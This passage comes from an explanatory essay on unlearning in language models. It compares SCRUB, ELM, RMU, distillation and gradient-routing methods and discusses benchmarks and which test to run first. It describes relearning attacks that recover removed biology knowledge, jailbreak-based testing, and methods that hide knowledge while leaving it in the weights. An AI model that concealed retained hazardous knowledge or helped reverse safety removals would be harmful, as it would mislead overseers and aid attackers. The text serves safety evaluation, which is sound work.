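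α × D(retain set) + γ × error on the retain set − D(forget set)

Here D is the average KL divergence between the original's predictions and the copy's, and α and γ are weights the developer chooses. Training on both sets at once made the results swing back and forth, so SCRUB alternates between them and finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

SCRUB pushes the error on the forget set very high, which suits a developer who wants to correct bad labels. In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 training images from two classes. A model trained on them mistook one class for the other on 92 of 200 test images. SCRUB reduced the number of mistakes to about 20, close to the 18 made by a model retrained without the mislabeled images.

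SCRUB overshot when it removed 100 images from a classifier for privacy. A simple membership test could then tell those images from unseen ones with 78% accuracy. The test's accuracy was 65% on the original model and 54% on one retrained without the images, so SCRUB had made them easier to identify than they were before.

Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added rewinding. The developer saves a copy of the model after each pass and sets aside some unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. Once training ends, the model's error on the unseen examples is roughly the error that a model that never saw the forget set would have on it. The developer then restores the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to this estimate. In the same test, rewinding lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.7%.

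SCRUB shows that correcting labels and protecting privacy can require different levels of error. But this conflict is between two kinds of output, and a model can answer every question wrongly while its weights still contain the right answers. Alon and Dar also tuned SCRUB and four other methods towards either target, so a method's target depends partly on its settings.

Rewinding could still make the removal less durable. An earlier copy is usually closer to the original weights, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that models close to their original weights tend to relearn faster. A relearning attack on both the rewound copy and the final one would show how large this effect is.

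### A method that aims for fluency

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, made fluency on the removed subject an explicit goal. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own idea of how a novice writes. The researchers put one of two introductions before a passage from the forget set, presenting it as the work of an expert or of a novice. They then compute a target probability for each possible next token:

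target ∝ p(token) × (p(token, novice introduction) ÷ p(token, expert introduction))^η

Tokens that an expert would be more likely to write become less probable. η sets the strength of this effect, and Gandikota and colleagues used 500. At that setting, a token that is 1% less likely after the novice introduction has its probability multiplied by about 0.007 before rescaling. The target therefore exaggerates a novice's ignorance and differs from how a model that never studied the subject would write.

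ELM's training objective has three terms:

total = λ₁ × erase + λ₂ × retain + λ₃ × fluency

The erase term pulls the model towards the target on the forget set, and the retain term keeps it close to the original model on other text. For the fluency term, the researchers generate continuations of forget-set prompts using the target probabilities, then train the model on them. They train only a small adapter on a few early layers.

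On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU lowered the WMDP biology score by about the same amount, from 64% to around 30%. But ELM's answers on the removed subject were much more fluent. The fluency score measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict, so lower is better. The original model scored 6.0, ELM 10.9 and RMU 24.8. Without its fluency term, ELM scored 29.8 and produced gibberish.

The smaller models showed slightly more hazardous knowledge when trained to stay fluent. On Llama 3 8B, adding the fluency term at half strength improved the fluency score from 22 to 8 but raised the biology score from 28% to 34%. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights stayed fluent without the term, and their biology scores were slightly lower. Fluency and removal therefore conflict somewhat, but the conflict seems to shrink as models grow. These scores were taken before any attack, so they measure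 how much knowledge the model shows, not how much an attacker could recover.

Fluency is also different from natural-looking ignorance. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues trained ELM to acknowledge that the subject was harmful and suggest a more cheerful one. In one of their examples, the model drifts from a question about a viral protein to the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*, so a reader would soon notice that something was wrong.

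### Whether fluent methods are easier to reverse

When Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned their Zephyr model on the forget set, its biology score rose from 29.7% to only 42.2%. The model recovered much more in a later test, in which Rosati and colleagues applied ELM to Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it on questions from the benchmark itself. Its score rose from 20% to between 61% and 67% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. The choice of training text may explain part of the difference.

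RMU scrambles the model's activations and is not designed to keep its output fluent, but at the fastest learning rate in the same test it lasted only 23 steps to ELM's 20. It lasted much longer at the slowest rate, where ELM passed 60% after 120 steps and RMU was still at 56% after 510. An attacker can choose the faster rate, so RMU's advantage would be about three steps.

Gandikota and colleagues found that both methods produce unusual activations in the early layers when the model processes text about the removed subject. With ELM, the size of the activations returns to normal by the middle layers, whereas with RMU it stays abnormal in the later layers too. This extra disruption makes RMU easier to detect without making it much harder to undo.

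We can roughly compare four methods that appear in two separate studies. Dorna and colleagues scored each one's privacy using four membership tests, where 1 means that the model looks like a retrained one. Rosati and colleagues counted the steps each model took to relearn what had been removed, and the counts shown here are for one mid-range learning rate. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model during training.

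| Method | Privacy score, invented authors | Steps to pass 60%, WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 40 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 30 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 40 |
| Gradient difference | 0.003 | 70 |

Removal by gradient difference was the easiest to detect and lasted longest, as a trade-off between natural-looking ignorance and durability would predict. But how long it lasted varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 steps. Models treated with SimNPO and NPO relearned equally fast, although their privacy scores differ tenfold. The table is weak evidence either way because it covers only four methods and each study tested them on different material. Still, a large trade-off among current methods looks unlikely, since even removal by gradient difference lasted only 70 steps.

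A direct test would be to run a trace detector and a relearning attack on the same models, half of them trained with ELM's fluency term. Peleg and colleagues came close to this when they compared activations with attack results. Natural-looking activations and durability tended to go together for the attack that put examples in the prompt, but not for every attack.

### The computing

Making a model look ignorant takes little computing compared with making it ignorant. Rewinding needs only some saved copies and a set of unseen examples, and ELM's fluency term needs some generated text. Durable removal has so far taken a large share of the computing used for the original training, at least against an attacker with plenty of the removed material. A developer who wants only natural-looking answers can therefore add them without taking much computing away from durable removal. Full indistinguishability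 could take much more, because the only sure way to get it is to retrain.

The compute-heavy methods can also produce both natural-looking ignorance and durable removal. Retraining does so automatically. Distilling the unlearned model into fresh weights makes removal durable, but the student copies whatever the teacher writes, including gibberish and odd refusals. A developer who wants both should therefore make the teacher's answers look natural before distilling it.

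UNDO, the less compute-intensive version, still took 60 to 80% of the computing used for retraining. But *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* points out that distillation is already routine, so many companies would do most of that computing anyway. The essay also cites work on "subliminal learning", in which a student acquired a teacher's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data only if both had started from the same weights. This is another reason to start the student from fresh weights.

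### Confining a subject to removable weights

Developers can also plan for removal before they train the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside part of a network for the unwanted subject. In ordinary training, each piece of text can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer blocks some of those changes, so text about the subject mostly changes the reserved weights. After training, the developer deletes those weights and briefly retrains the model to repair the damage.

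The method can work even if the developer has labelled only some of the relevant text, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights are useful for a subject, the model also uses them when it trains on unlabelled text about that subject. The rest of the network then has fewer errors to correct and learns less about the subject.

Gradient routing was tested on a small model trained on children's stories, with trees and forests as the unwanted subject. When some of the relevant stories had no label, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering out the labelled ones, even after an attacker had retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When every relevant story had a label, filtering was the most durable method. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it was applied to.

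One experiment, in a model with 700 million weights, routed only 20 virology-related tokens to a reserved set of weights. Deleting those weights damaged the model's performance on everything, but 32 steps of ordinary training repaired most of the damage. After an attacker trained the model on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set, its loss on that subject was still 0.18 above the starting level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary web text. However, training on two documents is a very small attack.

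Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Some text known to be about other things passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model in the usual way.

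They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. They compared this method with RMU and two data filters, a weak one that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The attacker then trained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

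The last two columns of the table give performance in terms of training compute. A figure of −5% means the model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn | General knowledge | Related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | +10% | −7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | +15% | −67% |
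| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | −5% | −38% |

Selective gradient masking was as durable as the strict filter and kept more knowledge of the related sciences. It lost a modest amount of general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues also give the loss as 6%). The filtered models gained general knowledge only because the computing saved by filtering went to training on more articles about other subjects.

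The method also worked well when some labels were missing. In a bilingual model with 64 million weights, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in larger models, but even the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

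It is less clear whether such a model looks naturally ignorant. Shilov and colleagues had to adjust its token probabilities before measuring its loss, because deleting the weights can leave relevant tokens with extremely low probabilities. Anyone who can see the probabilities might notice this. A developer could make the same adjustment before release, but we can't tell from average loss whether a classifier would still recognise the model's writing.

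One training run can also produce two models, a full version for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. With the settings in the table, the full version was poor at biology. Looser settings made it much better, but deleting the reserved weights then removed somewhat less knowledge.

The main drawback is that the developer must choose the subject before training begins. That is feasible for dangerous pathogens, but it does not help someone who asks a company to remove her address from a model that has already been trained.

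### The attention

Competition for researchers' attention is more serious, because the usual scores depend little on durability. Dorna and colleagues identify TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most widely used benchmarks. Their main scores do not measure relearning, so a researcher can do well on all three with a method that an attacker could reverse in 30 steps.

OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues' software for running these benchmarks together, includes a ranking of eight methods on TOFU. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of three scores, which is low if any one of them is low. The scores measure how little the model shows of the removed facts, how well it passes membership tests, and how useful it remains.

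Gradient difference had the best forgetting score, 0.97, but came last overall because of its privacy score. SimNPO came first with a forgetting score of only 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.31. This ranking is sensible for privacy but could be badly wrong for biosecurity, because it does not take relearning into account. A method with perfect scores for forgetting and usefulness but 0.05 for privacy would get 0.14 overall, however well it resisted an attacker.

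Some researchers hope that better imitation will also make removal more durable. Cho and colleagues suspect that unlearning is easy to reverse because the usual scores favour methods that hide knowledge, and they expect methods developed with FADE to withstand attacks better. The Korean experiment is strong evidence against relying on this, because the copy of the bilingual model would probably have scored well on FADE. FADE would be a useful check on how a model sounds, but a researcher who optimised only for it could end up with a model like that copy.

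### A test that combines the two goals

Dorna and colleagues' relearning test is a better model for future benchmarks. It compares how far the same training raises a chosen measure of knowledge in a retrained model and in an unlearned one:

R = rise in the retrained model ÷ rise in the unlearned model, up to a maximum of 1

If both models start at 0.20, and the same training raises the retrained model to 0.30 and the unlearned one to 0.45, then R is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. This suggests that the unlearned model still held some of the knowledge. The test therefore measures durability, which biosecurity needs, by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, as privacy researchers favour.

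Dorna and colleagues graded each measure by averaging R over many unlearned models, excluding any that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of a text a model can complete word for word from its opening. It scored 0.68 on the relearning test.

The same formula could rank methods if benchmark designers added it to the other scores. For hazardous knowledge, they should drop the maximum of 1, because it gives a model no extra credit for being harder to teach than a retrained one. They would also need to test several learning rates and budgets, since a method can look durable at one setting and fail at another.

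Such a benchmark would take little extra work. Membership scores and the relearning test both need a retrained model, which is easy to make when the facts are invented. Without that model, researchers can't properly tune a method for either goal. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of their tuning because developers don't normally have a retrained model to compare with.

### Which test to run first

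A developer with limited time should start with the test whose failure would do the most harm.

| What the developer is removing | First test | The removal passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A personal record | A membership test on that person's own text | The model treats it like similar records it never saw |
| A hazardous subject, closed model | The strongest available prompts, including jailbreaks and supplied documents | The best reply gives an attacker no meaningful help |
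| A hazardous subject, open-weight model | Fine-tuning with the largest budget a likely attacker could have | Recovery would cost more than that budget |
| Items on a secret hazard list | Asking an examiner to pick the removed items from a longer list | The examiner does no better than chance |

For a personal record, the developer should repeat the membership test after some ordinary fine-tuning, because the record might come back, as the forgotten aeroplane pictures did after training on other pictures. If the developer is publishing the weights, the test should also use whatever an outsider could learn from them.

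A closed model belongs in the third row if customers can fine-tune it, unless the company repeats the removal after each customer fine-tunes it. In the second and third rows, a test for traces can be done later, because the removal is usually not secret.

The secret list is the hardest case, particularly in an open-weight model, because the developer has to keep people from both identifying the items and recovering them. These goals may conflict, since Mou and colleagues' more thorough removals were easier to identify. Broad filtering before training avoids that problem. If the model is already trained and its developer cannot afford to retrain it, keeping the weights private may be safer than relying on any current unlearning method.
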